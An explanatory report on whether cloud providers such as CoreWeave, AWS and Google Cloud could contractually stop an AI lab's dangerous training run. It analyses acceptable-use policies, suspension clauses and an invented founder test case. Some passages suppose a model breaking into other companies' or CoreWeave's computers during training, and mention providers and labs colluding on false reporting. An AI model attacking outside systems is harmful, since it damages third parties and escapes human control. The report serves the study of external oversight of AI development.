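# Whether cloud and chip suppliers can stop an AI lab's training run

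## How AI labs rent compute, and what a supplier would need to stop a training run

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, that build large AI models. They train their models on specialised chips in data centres, and many rent this processing capacity, called compute, from other companies. A cloud provider keeps physical control of the machines it rents out, so it could in principle switch off a customer's training run, the long job in which a lab trains a model. It is less clear whether a provider could do so under a private contract, over a safety concern and without a government order. That depends largely on how training works, who owns which equipment, and what the parties have signed.

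### What a training run needs

A large model consists of billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in small steps. In each step, every chip processes its share of a batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then combine their results over a fast network and update the weights. Most labs use GPUs (graphics processing units). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by engineers at Meta, reports an average step length of about 20 seconds. At that pace, a 90-day run takes nearly 400,000 steps.

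The chips combine their results at every step, so one broken GPU can halt the whole run. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling the performance of training runs, cites Meta's Llama 3 run, which had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Larger clusters fail more often, and Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Recovery took up to 10 minutes in their experiments, which would leave 44 per cent of the time for training. Their remedy was to divide the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each with its own copy of the model, so that the other groups can keep training while one restarts.

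A lab also wants its chips side by side, or at least in neighbouring buildings, because distance slows communication between them. In Meta's network, signals between GPUs in different buildings take about 30 times as long as signals within one rack. A lab therefore cannot easily assemble a cluster from spare machines in several cities. It also needs a great deal of electricity in one place. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had more than 850 megawatts of active power across 43 data centres at the end of 2025, or about 20 megawatts a site on average, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The report lists a shortage of power first among the risks to the business.

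A supplier would also need to act before the run ends. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts the run behind OpenAI's GPT-4 at 90 to 100 days. The largest data centre of December 2025 could have repeated that run 23 times a month, but labs can also use the extra capacity for larger models and more experiments. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, estimates that the length of the largest runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs to reach a maximum of about nine months around 2027, because a lab planning a longer run would do better to start later, with better chips and methods.

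### Why a stop does not erase the model

Labs guard against all these failures by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and whatever else the job needs to resume. The training software writes a checkpoint to permanent storage at regular intervals. After a failure, the software loads the last checkpoint and continues from there, so the lab loses only the work done since.

That loss is small. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on faster recovery, reports that the largest runs commonly save a checkpoint every 100 steps, or roughly every half hour. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that with checkpoints every 30 minutes, a failure on Llama 3's roughly 16,000 GPUs wasted 4,096 GPU-hours on average (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour), or about a quarter of an hour for the whole cluster. Smaller clusters may save less often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured a mean loss of 0.98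 hours over 23 interrupted runs on 504 GPUs, with checkpoints 2.2 hours apart for part of the training.

A supplier that cut the service would thus do to the run, at first, what faulty memory chips already do every day. Routine maintenance of the host machines does it as well: it caused 42 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues counted on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. What sets a deliberate stop apart is how long the machines stay off. The lab loses calendar time, and perhaps its lead over a competitor, but it keeps the model, provided that it can get at the files. (They may well sit on the supplier's own storage.)

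Stopping a run keeps the model from becoming more capable on the supplier's machines, but it doesn't affect checkpoints the lab has already saved. If tests halfway through the run have found that the model can do something dangerous, the checkpoint from that day can do it too.

### From chip maker to lab

Several companies stand between a chip and the lab that uses it. A chip maker such as Nvidia or AMD designs the chip, and server makers build it into machines. A data-centre owner provides the building, with power and cooling. A cloud provider fills the building with machines, connects them and rents them to customers such as AI labs. The cloud provider can itself depend heavily on other companies. CoreWeave, for example, has few suppliers for important components. Its existing data centres are in leased buildings, so after a power cut it may have to wait for the landlord and the utility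 to restore supply. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent Nvidia chips from CoreWeave for several years, under what CoreWeave's chief executive called a "multibillion-dollar contract" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026).

Some companies fill more than one role in this chain. Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave, owns shares in it, and has agreed to buy, until 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave's customers don't use. That agreement is worth $6.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). Some large general cloud companies both compete with CoreWeave and rent from it. A few labs, including Google's, belong to a company that runs its own cloud.

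Each of these companies could refuse to supply something, but not all of them could stop a run that is already under way. By then the chip maker has shipped its chips, so its refusal would affect only the next cluster. A landlord could cut the power, but that would shut down every customer in the building. Only the cloud provider can shut out a single customer without affecting the others, so most of the discussion is about cloud providers.

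### What the lab rents, and what it signs

Cloud providers come in two broad types. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, mainly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which sell all kinds of computing to all kinds of customers. GPU clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which the press also calls neoclouds, mostly rent out AI chips. They are younger and smaller than the hyperscalers, but CoreWeave counts nine of the ten leading model providers among its users.

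Either type of company can rent out machines as bare metal. On an ordinary cloud, the provider runs a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides each physical machine into several virtual ones. A bare-metal customer gets the whole machine without that layer, which makes it faster, and controls the software on it. The provider still controls the building, the power and the network, so it can cut the customer off, but it sees less of what the machine is doing.

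The contract for a large rental usually has three parts, all of which are in CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which CoreWeave filed with the US securities regulator. The master services agreement (MSA) sets the terms for every later purchase, such as those on confidentiality, liability and suspension. Each purchase has its own order form, which lists the services to be provided. An order for "reserved instances" gives the customer exclusive use of a stated number and type of machines. The acceptable-use policy (AUP), attached as an exhibit, lists what the customer may not do with the service. OpenAI has to comply with it and is "solely responsible" for everything it runs on the machines. CoreWeave's agreement with Meta also uses order forms and reserved instances.

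Most of CoreWeave's customers sign take-or-pay contracts for several years (about five, on a weighted average), so they owe the rent whether or not they use the machines. This makes it expensive for a lab to leave early. The provider also depends on the contract, because it has usually borrowed against the lab's promise to pay.

### The test case

The test case is an invented lab whose founder holds enough votes to overrule the board and the investors. The lab rents 20,000 GPUs from one provider for three years at $2.50 per GPU-hour, or about $438 million a year and $1.3 billion in total. It starts a 90-day training run on these GPUs. Halfway through, the lab's own tests show that the model has a dangerous capability. Some staff members object. The founder hears them out but continues the run, which breaks no law.

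The figures are realistic for a serious lab that is not among the largest. The cluster is slightly larger than the one Meta used for Llama 3 and a fifth of the size that Salpekar and colleagues discuss. Halfway through, the run has used $54 million of rent. If the provider cut the service then, and the lab had been saving checkpoints every half hour, the lost work would be worth about $12,500 on average. Each day the machines then stood idle would waste $1.2 million of rent, whoever paid it.

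### Why outsiders have looked to suppliers

In this case, the board has no power over the founder, the staff can only object, and the law doesn't address the situation. The cloud provider is outside the company and can cut off its compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines at length what providers in that position could do, though its focus is on helping governments regulate AI rather than on restraining founders. It argues that regulators depend on what AI companies report about themselves, which the companies have growing incentives to obscure, while a handful of cloud providers can see who is using compute on a very large scale.

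One proposal gives compute providers four roles. As securers, they would protect the lab's models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would keep information on who used how much compute. As verifiers, they would check the customer's identity and whether its work matches what it has declared. As enforcers, they would restrict or withdraw compute when a customer breaks the rules. The pattern comes from other industries. Banks have to check identities and block illicit payments, and airlines have to refuse certain passengers.

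Nearly all of this assumes there is a public rule to enforce, and the test case has none. Later proposals also assume one, such as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which would have governments or an international body require providers to refuse unverified users large amounts of compute. In a short passage that does apply to the founder, Heim and colleagues point out that providers could write safety conditions for AI development into their own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a regulator.

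*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI systems in use, reports the objection that control through compute is partly obsolete because people can download the weights of some capable models and run them outside the few big clouds. This seems right about finished models, but it applies much less to a training run that still needs 20,000 GPUs for another 45 days.

### Four conditions for real leverage

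Cutting off a customer is technically easy. Heim and colleagues rate closing a customer's account as "highly feasible", and providers already do it widely. But this gives the provider power over the founder only if the provider has a right to stop the service, knows what the lab is training, and has a reason to act that outweighs what the provider would lose. The lab must also be unable to get round the stop quickly.

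A provider that cuts off a paying customer without a contractual right to do so breaches the contract and may owe damages. A large lab can negotiate limits on that right. For example, CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service only on a short list of grounds.

A provider may also not know that a training run is dangerous. Heim and colleagues think that providers can probably recognise a large training run and measure the compute it uses, mostly from data they already collect. But without the customer's code and data, a provider cannot check whether the lab has run a particular test on the model. In the test case, only the lab's own test results show the danger, so the provider would have to hear of it from the lab or from the staff who objected.

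A provider that stopped a training run would put up to $438 million a year at risk. Its reasons to act could include its own view of the danger, its reputation and any liability it feared, all of which would be hard to put a figure on. Investment ties make the incentives worse. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where provider and lab have close financial links, as Microsoft had with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, because both sides gain from fast progress.

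The last condition is demanding because a lab that still has its checkpoints can resume on any suitable cluster, and a lab with a second supplier or its own data centre may already have one. Heim and colleagues expect some customers to split their runs among several providers to escape oversight, but note that few providers can supply enough compute. The founder in the test case has only one provider, but needs far fewer chips than the largest labs, so more providers could supply them. How long the run stays stopped would depend on how quickly another supplier could offer 20,000 free GPUs in one place.

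## What acceptable-use policies forbid

Cloud providers publish standard terms that bind every customer who has not negotiated different ones. These terms include an acceptable-use policy (AUP) and a longer customer agreement, which sets out how the provider may respond to a breach. The lab in the test case is probably large enough to negotiate limits on that response, but negotiations usually start from the public terms, which also show which uses providers have thought to forbid.

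The acceptable-use policies of AWS, Google Cloud and CoreWeave do not forbid training a dangerous model. But they contain broad words, such as "harm" and "risk", that a provider could try to interpret as covering a training run.

### What the policies prohibit

AWS (2021) has the shortest list. Its *Acceptable Use Policy*, last updated in July 2021, forbids illegal or fraudulent activity, violations of other people's rights, encouragement of "violence, terrorism, or other serious harm", anything that promotes child sexual abuse, attacks on the security of any computer or network, and spam. The policy is older than ChatGPT and does not mention AI.

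Google Cloud's current policy has nine prohibitions that apply to all the services it covers. They cover much the same ground, but the one on unauthorised access protects only Google's own services and equipment. Google Cloud (2025) adds restrictions in its October 2025 *Terms of Service*, including a ban on "High-Risk Activities".

CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) is the broadest of the three. It forbids activities that are "harmful to others" or would harm CoreWeave's reputation, content that creates a risk to public safety or health, and technology that "may damage" any computer system. The list is "not exhaustive", and CoreWeave may act against any other use that it decides falls within the policy's scope.

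Most of these rules concern illegal acts or harm to networks and other people. They apply to rented machines as well as to the provider's other services. Rules written specifically for AI mostly apply to hosted AI services, where the provider runs a model and the customer sends it requests. Google Cloud's *Terms Change Summary* (2026) dates the company's use restrictions for AI services to June 2023 and a clause on the abuse of generative AI to October 2024. Under that clause, Google uses automated tools to look for abuse of its generative AI services and may log a customer's prompts to check for violations. A lab that trains its own model on rented GPUs sends no prompts to Google's models, so the clause gives Google no power over the training run.

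Google has added a paragraph on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to its AUP since the version that Google Cloud (2026) published in February. The paragraph uses definitions from Google's terms for particular services, so it may not cover a lab's own model on rented machines. Oracle seems to make a similar distinction. Its July 2026 service descriptions cover GPU services in a separate chapter and put xAI's AUP and the licences for Meta's Llama models in appendices, which suggests that those rules apply to the models and not to the GPUs.

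### How a provider can respond

At all three companies, the provider decides whether a customer has broken the rules. The AWS *Customer Agreement* (June 2026) requires AWS only to "reasonably determine" that there is a material breach or one of several listed risks. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) make any violation of its acceptable-use policy a breach of contract.

| Provider | Who decides | Notice before suspension | What the provider may do |
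|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | AWS, if it "reasonably determines" a material breach or risk | None beyond telling the customer | Suspend at once; terminate if the customer does not fix the problem in 30 days, or immediately if nobody can fix it; terminate for any reason on 30 days' notice |
| Google Cloud | Google, if it "becomes aware" of a violation | A request to correct the violation, then 24 hours; none on some grounds | Suspend until the customer corrects the violation; terminate for a material breach that lasts 30 days after notice; terminate for any reason on 30 days' notice |
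| CoreWeave | CoreWeave, "in its good faith discretion" | None | Suspend or terminate; for reserved machines, cancel the order at the end of the month and refund part of the price |

Google's 24-hour rule protects the customer less than it seems to. A separate clause lets Google suspend a customer immediately, "notwithstanding" the 24-hour rule, for breaching the restrictions in the terms of service, one of which forbids violating the AUP. Read literally, this lets Google skip the waiting period for any AUP violation, although a customer could reply that the 24-hour rule would then be pointless.

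Google has also widened its right to terminate. Since September, it may end the contract immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer's breach is impossible to cure, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. AWS could still suspend service for a material breach under its agreement of 14 August, according to ConductAtlas' *AWS may suspend for material breach* (2026).

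These terms also affect whether a lab can get at its checkpoints. After an ordinary termination, AWS keeps the customer's files for 30 days and lets the customer retrieve them if it has paid. AWS doesn't promise this after a termination for cause. When Google suspends a project, Google Cloud shuts down its workloads and users lose access to its resources. A lab that kept its only checkpoints in a suspended project could lose far more than half an hour of work. Oracle, at least in its contracts for NetSuite business software, keeps the customer's data available during a suspension but requires the customer to keep paying, according to a clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Suspension for Ongoing Harm*.

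### Whether the founder breaches any of them

The founder in the test case breaks no law, and the model has not attacked anyone, so a provider would have to rely on the broader wording in its policy. The AWS policy gives the company little basis for acting. Its rule on serious harm forbids threatening, inciting, promoting or encouraging such harm, and training a model is none of these in the ordinary sense. Google forbids customers to distribute viruses and other "items of a destructive or deceptive nature", but the lab has not distributed anything yet.

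Google's ban on "High-Risk Activities" comes closer. Cloud contracts usually use such phrases for work in which deaths or injuries could be expected, such as air traffic control, life support or weaponry. The ban might well cover a lab building a model to design weapons. To apply it to the founder's general-purpose model, Google would have to show that the training itself could be expected to lead to injury, and so far the only evidence is a test result.

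AWS's customer agreement gives it a better argument than its AUP does. The agreement lets AWS suspend a customer whose use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party". If the lab's tests showed that the model could break into computers, AWS could plausibly claim such a risk, particularly if the lab guarded the model poorly. The claim would be weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because "security" in a cloud contract normally means computer security. AWS may also suspend a use that could expose AWS or anyone else to liability, but it would need some idea of who might sue and for what.

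CoreWeave's policy gives it the most grounds for stopping a run. A model that can hack is arguably technology that "may damage" a computer system, and one that can help make a pathogen arguably creates a risk to public health. The lab may also have breached the policy by testing for these dangers. CoreWeave forbids "any security or malware research on or using CoreWeave Services" without its written consent, and testing whether a model can write malware looks a lot like such research. The policy also requires customers to report suspected violations to CoreWeave with a full explanation. A founder who thought the run might be a violation would have to report it, though he would presumably decide that it wasn't one.

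### Why a court might resist

If the lab sued, a judge would normally start from the ordinary meaning of the words and read them in context. CoreWeave's phrase "harmful to others" introduces examples such as Ponzi schemes and phishing, and its mention of public safety is in a paragraph on violent, harassing or abusive content. The lab could argue that the policy is about fraud and abusive material, and that a file of model weights is neither. CoreWeave would reply that its list of examples isn't exhaustive.

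When a term has two reasonable readings, courts tend to choose the one less favorable to the party that wrote it. This helps a customer who accepted the standard terms, but much less if lawyers for both sides negotiated the wording.

New York law governs CoreWeave's public terms, and California law governs Google's for most customers. Both states read into contracts a duty of good faith that limits how a company may use its discretion. A provider could not use "harm" as a pretext to free up GPUs for someone who pays more. The duty would be less of an obstacle to a provider honestly alarmed by the lab's test results, but the provider would still need a sound reading of the contract.

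A provider that lost in court might not owe much under the standard terms. AWS, Google and CoreWeave cap their liability at about what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and AWS and Google also exclude lost profits. If the lab's lease began on the same day as the run, the cap would be $54 million halfway through the run. The lab might prefer to ask for a court order restoring the service, an option Google's terms leave open.

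### If the model attacks an outside system

If the model breaks into another company's computers during training, the case is much easier for AWS and CoreWeave, because both forbid attacks on anyone's systems. The founder could not excuse himself by saying he never ordered the attack, because AWS holds customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, authorised or not, and CoreWeave may suspend or terminate service even if the violation is unintentional.

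Google would have to rely on its bans on illegal activity and on violating the legal rights of others, because its ban on unauthorised access would not cover a victim outside Google. Computer-crime laws generally require intent, so the lab might dispute that anything illegal had happened. It would have more trouble denying that it had violated the victim's rights.

Even a clear breach may stop the run only briefly. Google must lift a suspension once the customer has fixed the problem, and AWS may terminate for cause only if the problem lasts 30 days or cannot be fixed. The founder could cut the cluster off from the internet, show the provider that the attack could not happen again, and resume training the same dangerous model from the last checkpoint. CoreWeave could refuse to take him back, because its policy allows termination without a chance to fix the problem.

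### If the lab breaks its own safety policy

Many labs publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Suppose the founder's lab has promised in such a framework to pause training after a result like this one, and he carries on anyway. AWS, Google and CoreWeave do not require customers to follow the safety policies they set for themselves, so breaking the promise does not in itself breach the suppliers' acceptable-use policies.

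A provider could try to call a lab's breach of its own published framework fraud or deception, which all three acceptable-use policies forbid. But a company that sincerely makes a promise and later abandons it has not usually committed fraud. The provider's case would be stronger if the founder were still telling investors or customers that the lab was following the framework. It would be stronger still if a law required the lab to follow the framework, because a breach would then be illegal and the ordinary ban on illegal use might apply.

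### Changing the policy during the run

A provider without a suitable rule might be able to add one, because all three companies claim the right to change their policies by posting a new version online. If so, the safety conditions that Heim and colleagues propose for the terms of service would need no negotiation.

A change to AWS's policy takes effect as soon as AWS posts it, and customers accept it by continuing to use the service. In the test case, the founder would accept the new rule by leaving the run going. Google may make "commercially reasonable" updates to its AUP, and material ones normally take effect after 30 days. If Google posted a material new rule on day 45 of the 90-day run, it would normally apply from day 75. Google could also stop the run on day 75 by giving 30 days' notice of termination on day 45, even without a breach or a new rule.

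CoreWeave's terms are less consistent. The AUP allows changes at any time, but the terms of service describe the AUP as "effective at the time the Customer creates an Account". A customer could argue that only the version in force when they signed up applies, and the rule that unclear terms are read against their author would support the argument. US courts have also been wary of holding customers to changes they had no real notice of. A provider that wrote a new rule to stop one particular customer would risk a claim of bad faith.

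AWS has so far made modest use of its power to revise its customer agreement. AWS's *What's Changed* (2026) lists the revisions since 2015, most of which concern postal addresses, local subsidiaries or clearer wording. None adds a safety rule for AI training. Google has been more active on AI. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, its October 2026 terms extended the restrictions on customers to cover "AI Agents", but this rule still governs what customers do with AI systems, not which models they may train.

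A lab can protect itself against such changes in its contract. Under Google's terms, an order form prevails over the AUP if the two conflict. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI defines the AUP as the policy "in the form attached", which appears to mean a fixed text. A new version on CoreWeave's website would therefore not by itself bind OpenAI.

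## Suspension and termination clauses in negotiated contracts

CoreWeave has filed two of its negotiated contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, one signed with Meta in December 2023 and the other with OpenAI in May 2025. Both are framework agreements of 15 to 18 pages, and CoreWeave has redacted many of the numbers and a few whole passages. It did not file the order forms or the text of the exhibits, which include the acceptable use policy (AUP).

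A violation of the AUP can end Meta's contract, though not quickly. CoreWeave has given up the right to terminate OpenAI's contract for such a violation, even if the customer is also breaking the law.

### When CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI

Under Section 2(d) of its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave "may not suspend" the service "at any time for any reason", apart from listed exceptions. It may suspend to comply with a law-enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires suspension, or with a legally binding demand from a regulator that oversees CoreWeave. It may also suspend for planned outages that both sides have agreed, during force majeure (an unforeseeable event beyond its control, such as a war or a power failure), or at OpenAI's request. Section 11(a) also allows suspension over unpaid bills, but only if OpenAI does not dispute them and has ignored a notice for a number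 of days that CoreWeave has redacted.

None of these exceptions covers a dangerous model. CoreWeave could hardly call a lab's test result force majeure, because the result does not prevent it from supplying the machines. It could not justify a long stop as maintenance, because OpenAI has to agree to the maintenance windows. An informal request from a government official would not excuse a stop either. If a court or the police ordered one, CoreWeave would have to help OpenAI challenge the order if OpenAI wanted to.

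The list also omits attacks on CoreWeave's own network. If OpenAI's model broke into confidential files on CoreWeave's systems, another section would require CoreWeave to take "all appropriate steps to minimize harm" in consultation with OpenAI. CoreWeave could argue that disconnecting the machines was such a step. OpenAI could reply that section 2(d) permits only the suspensions it names.

Any suspension has to end as soon as its cause does. OpenAI generally pays nothing for the time the machines are off, unless its own breach was the only reason for the court's or regulator's order. In the test case, even a permitted suspension would usually cost CoreWeave $1.2 million a day.

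### What happens if OpenAI breaks the AUP

Section 3(a) requires OpenAI to follow the AUP. It then lists the documents whose material violation counts as a material breach, which can end the contract. The list includes the order form, the maintenance policy, two agreements on personal and medical data, and the technical documentation. It omits the AUP, although a similar list just before includes it. The omission looks deliberate, because section 9(c) covers AUP violations separately.

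Under section 9(c), CoreWeave "shall not have the right to terminate" if OpenAI uses the service unlawfully or violates the acceptable use policy. Its "sole remedy" is an indemnity, which means that if an outsider sued CoreWeave over the misuse, OpenAI would pay for the defence and any damages. The contract caps most liabilities but not this one.

Such an indemnity would cost the founder in the test case nothing at first, because nobody outside the lab has suffered harm or sued. It might deter him if he expected the model to cause damage that victims could trace to the lab. But a lab can't pay out more than it has, so the indemnity deters least where the possible damage is greatest.

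The last sentence of section 9(c) seems to weaken the ban on termination, because it lets both sides keep whatever termination rights the contract gives them. CoreWeave could try to rely on that sentence, because an unlawful training run would also breach section 3(c), which requires OpenAI to obey the law, and a material breach normally allows termination. But this reading would leave the ban with almost no effect. The sentence more naturally preserves CoreWeave's right to terminate for other reasons, such as unpaid bills or insolvency.

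CoreWeave's public AUP allows it to suspend or terminate for any violation. If the copy attached to OpenAI's contract includes the same right, CoreWeave could also argue that this right prevails, because exhibits outrank the body of the contract when the two conflict. But section 9(c) applies "notwithstanding anything set forth in this Agreement to the contrary", and the contract defines "Agreement" to include the exhibits, so OpenAI probably has the stronger argument here too. The order forms rank above the exhibits and could in principle contain a safety clause.

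OpenAI's contract also removes one of the grounds that CoreWeave's public policy seemed to offer, the ban on unapproved security or malware research. The contract gives the customer the right to do such research, subject to some conditions, so CoreWeave would find it hard to object if a lab on these terms tested whether its model could write malware.

### How long it would take to end OpenAI's contract

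Under section 10(b), either side may terminate if the other becomes insolvent, or if it commits a material breach and does not cure it within a set number of days after written notice. CoreWeave has redacted the number of days. A party that has started to cure the breach and is using its best efforts can get more time, unless the breach is a failure to pay fees. The public text gives neither side a right to terminate without a reason, but section 10(c) reads only "intentionally omitted", so the parties may have deleted such a right.

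Section 10(e) requires CoreWeave to continue the service for a period after termination, which gives OpenAI time to move elsewhere. CoreWeave chooses the end date, between a minimum and a maximum that it has redacted, and must give at least two weeks' written notice. OpenAI pays for the service in the meantime and can shorten the period. Even if CoreWeave terminates over unpaid fees, it must continue the service, on conditions that are also redacted.

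CoreWeave may rent the machines to someone else only after this period. Section 10(d) then requires it to use its best efforts to do so, because the income reduces what OpenAI owes. If OpenAI thinks CoreWeave isn't trying hard enough, the two chief executives have to agree on what more it should do.

Suppose the cure period and the minimum period of continued service were both 30 days. If CoreWeave gave notice on day 45 of a 90-day run, it could not switch off the machines until day 105, which is 15 days after the run would have ended. A termination with notice that day would interrupt the run only if the two periods added up to less than 45 days, and CoreWeave would first need a breach that allowed it to terminate.

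### What Meta agreed to

Meta's contract makes any use that violates the AUP "a breach of this Agreement". It does not call this a material breach, so CoreWeave would have to show that the violation was serious. If Meta then failed to cure it within the redacted number of days, CoreWeave could terminate. The public text does not require CoreWeave to continue the service afterwards, and Meta is responsible for exporting any data it wants to keep before the term ends, so a lab on these terms would need to copy out its checkpoints by then.

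After such a termination, Meta owes all the fees for the rest of its orders, less whatever CoreWeave earns by renting the machines to others. In the test case, the fees for the remaining 1,050 days of the lease would be $1.26 billion. If CoreWeave immediately found a new customer at $2.00 per GPU-hour instead of $2.50, the lab would owe $252 million. At $2.50 or more, it would owe nothing. OpenAI's contract requires best efforts to find a new customer, but Meta's provides only that CoreWeave "may" do so.

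These terms make it much cheaper for a provider to act on its concerns, as long as it is right about the breach. It can collect at least the original rent from the old customer, the new one or both. However, a lab that had just lost its only cluster might not be able to pay.

CoreWeave may also suspend Meta's service immediately, "in CoreWeave's sole discretion", for emergency maintenance, to comply with a government or court demand, or to protect its own network and systems or those of its suppliers. It may also suspend service for late payment or failure to update billing details. Model safety is not a listed ground. If CoreWeave honestly feared that a model good at hacking would attack its network, its wide discretion would support a suspension, though only a temporary one. That discretion would not cover a model that was dangerous because of what it could do in biology.

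Meta accepted some other loose wording. It may not upload "injurious" materials without CoreWeave's approval, and at a stretch that term could include a dangerous checkpoint. The contract also defines the AUP as the policy at a web address, "a current version of which is attached". This suggests that CoreWeave can change the policy by editing the page, so a new rule on dangerous training might bind Meta even though it would not bind OpenAI. Meta would probably object that it never agreed to a change of that size.

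CoreWeave has not explained why OpenAI got so much more protection 17 months later. OpenAI may have had more bargaining power. OpenAI also rents bare metal, whereas Meta's contract covers a wider range of cloud services. A provider that runs less of the customer's software may be more willing to leave the customer responsible for it.

### The test case under both contracts

Suppose the founder's lab has the same contract terms as OpenAI, and CoreWeave learns of the test result on day 45. CoreWeave would have no right to suspend service or terminate the contract. It could try to persuade the founder to stop, or hope that a court or regulator orders a stop. Such an order is unlikely because the founder is breaking no law, and the contract's confidentiality rules limit what CoreWeave could volunteer to the authorities.

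Under Meta's terms, CoreWeave could give notice that the run violates the AUP's broad wording about public health or harmful technology. With a 30-day cure period, it could terminate on day 75, with 15 days of the run left. With a cure period of 45 days or more, the run would be over by the time CoreWeave could terminate. During the cure period, it would have to leave the machines on unless it could claim a risk to its own network.

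During the cure period, the founder could pause the run, which would probably cure the breach and give CoreWeave what it wanted. Or he could continue and, if the run finished before the period ended, claim that there was nothing left to cure. CoreWeave would reply that the dangerous model was still on its machines.

Threatening termination might work better than terminating. A founder who thought CoreWeave had a good case would be risking his cluster, and perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, for 45 more days of training. If he thought the case was weak, he could ignore the threat, and CoreWeave would have to decide whether to risk its own money on a debatable reading of "harm".

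The two contracts also differ on events that would give a provider clearer grounds:

| Event | On OpenAI's terms | On Meta's terms |
|---|---|---|
| The model breaks into another company's computers | Uncapped indemnity if the victim sues CoreWeave; no suspension without a binding order, and no termination | Termination if the breach is material and the lab does not cure it |
| The model attacks CoreWeave's own network | No express right to suspend | Immediate suspension |
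| A court orders CoreWeave to stop the run | Suspension for as long as the order requires | Suspension, with notice to the lab where the law allows |
| The lab stops paying undisputed bills | Suspension after notice and a grace period; termination possible, but the service may have to continue for a time | Suspension; repeated non-payment allows termination without a chance to cure |

Under OpenAI's terms, shown in the first row, a provider that saw its customer's model attack a third party would have to keep the machines running until someone with legal authority ordered it to stop.

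### If CoreWeave cut the lab off anyway

A provider can switch off machines whatever its contract says, and then argue about the consequences. New York law governs both contracts, and its normal remedy for a breach is damages that put the customer in the position it would have been in if the provider had kept to the contract.

The easiest loss to prove would be the extra cost of renting elsewhere. If the lab had to pay $3.00 per GPU-hour instead of $2.50, it would lose $240,000 a day, or $10.8 million over the remaining 45 days of the run and $252 million over the rest of the lease. The lab would also want compensation for losing its lead over competitors, but it would have to prove the lost profits with reasonable certainty, which is difficult for a model that does not exist yet.

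CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI caps damages at a redacted amount and excludes lost revenue and indirect losses. Neither limit applies to "willful misconduct" or gross negligence. A deliberate cut-off might not count as willful misconduct, because New York's highest court has read similar words narrowly. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), a software supplier had abandoned a contract that no longer suited it financially. The court held that an exception for "willful acts" required truly harmful conduct, such as intending to injure the customer, and did not cover a breach motivated only by economic self-interest.

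A provider that breached its contract out of alarm would have a better excuse than the software supplier. But its purpose would be to stop the lab's work, which the lab would call an intention to injure it. A judge could accept either argument, so the provider could not safely assume that the court would enforce the cap.

The Meta contract protects CoreWeave better on this point. It explicitly excludes damages for the cost of replacement services and for business interruption, and its public text has no exception for wilful misconduct, though one sentence is redacted where such an exception would go. New York courts generally refuse to enforce such limits in favor of a party that was grossly negligent or intended to harm the other. If a court did enforce them, a lab on Meta's terms might recover little more than the rent it had paid in advance.

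The founder would probably care less about damages than about getting the machines back. A New York court can order a company to perform a contract when money would not be an adequate remedy. The lab would argue that nobody else had 20,000 free GPUs in one place and that nobody could put a price on a lost lead. CoreWeave would answer that GPU time has a market price and that both sides had agreed in advance how much a breach could cost. In many commercial contracts, the parties agree that a breach would cause irreparable harm, but the public text of these two contains no such clause.

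The lab would need a court order within days, long before a full trial. A judge deciding on a temporary order looks at who is likely to win, whether the harm could be repaired later, and which side would suffer more. Section 2(d) is so clear that a lab on OpenAI's terms would have a strong case that it is likely to win. The danger of the model would count, if at all, when the judge considered which side would suffer more. A judge might well hesitate to order a company to help train a model that the lab had found dangerous in its own tests, and this is probably the provider's best chance in court.

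Even if a court later reversed the stop, it would still delay the run. If the lab took two weeks to get the service restored, the run would finish two weeks late, and the staff who objected would have that time to find allies outside the company.

CoreWeave would also have to answer to its lenders. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) amends a loan that depends on income from a separate OpenAI contract, dated 7 March 2025. The borrower, a CoreWeave subsidiary, must show billings and other receipts of at least 85 per cent of the projected amount over each three-month period. If billing had been exactly on plan, a suspension that stopped it would use up the 15 per cent margin in about two weeks. CoreWeave can cover a shortfall with its own money as often as it likes until 28 October 2026, and after that in no more than three months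 out of any four.

The same loan restricts changes to the borrower's main contracts if those changes would matter to the lenders. CoreWeave could therefore find it hard to add a safety clause to such a contract later, even if OpenAI agreed, because stopping the service under that clause would also stop the income that repays the loan.

### How far two contracts can be generalised

The filed contract may govern less than half of what OpenAI rents from CoreWeave. The March deal, which has its own master services agreement, accounts for up to $11.9 billion of the $22.4 billion total (CoreWeave, 2025). The loan papers mention that agreement but don't reproduce its suspension or termination clauses, which may be better or worse for OpenAI than those in the filed May contract.

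BamSEC's *CoreWeave Inc*, an index of the company's filed contracts, lists several more documents titled "Master Services Agreement", but from their titles and lengths they appear to be copies of the same two. BamSEC's *Cerebras Systems Inc* lists several redacted contracts that the AI chip maker filed as it prepared to go public. One is with G42, and none of the listed titles includes OpenAI's name.

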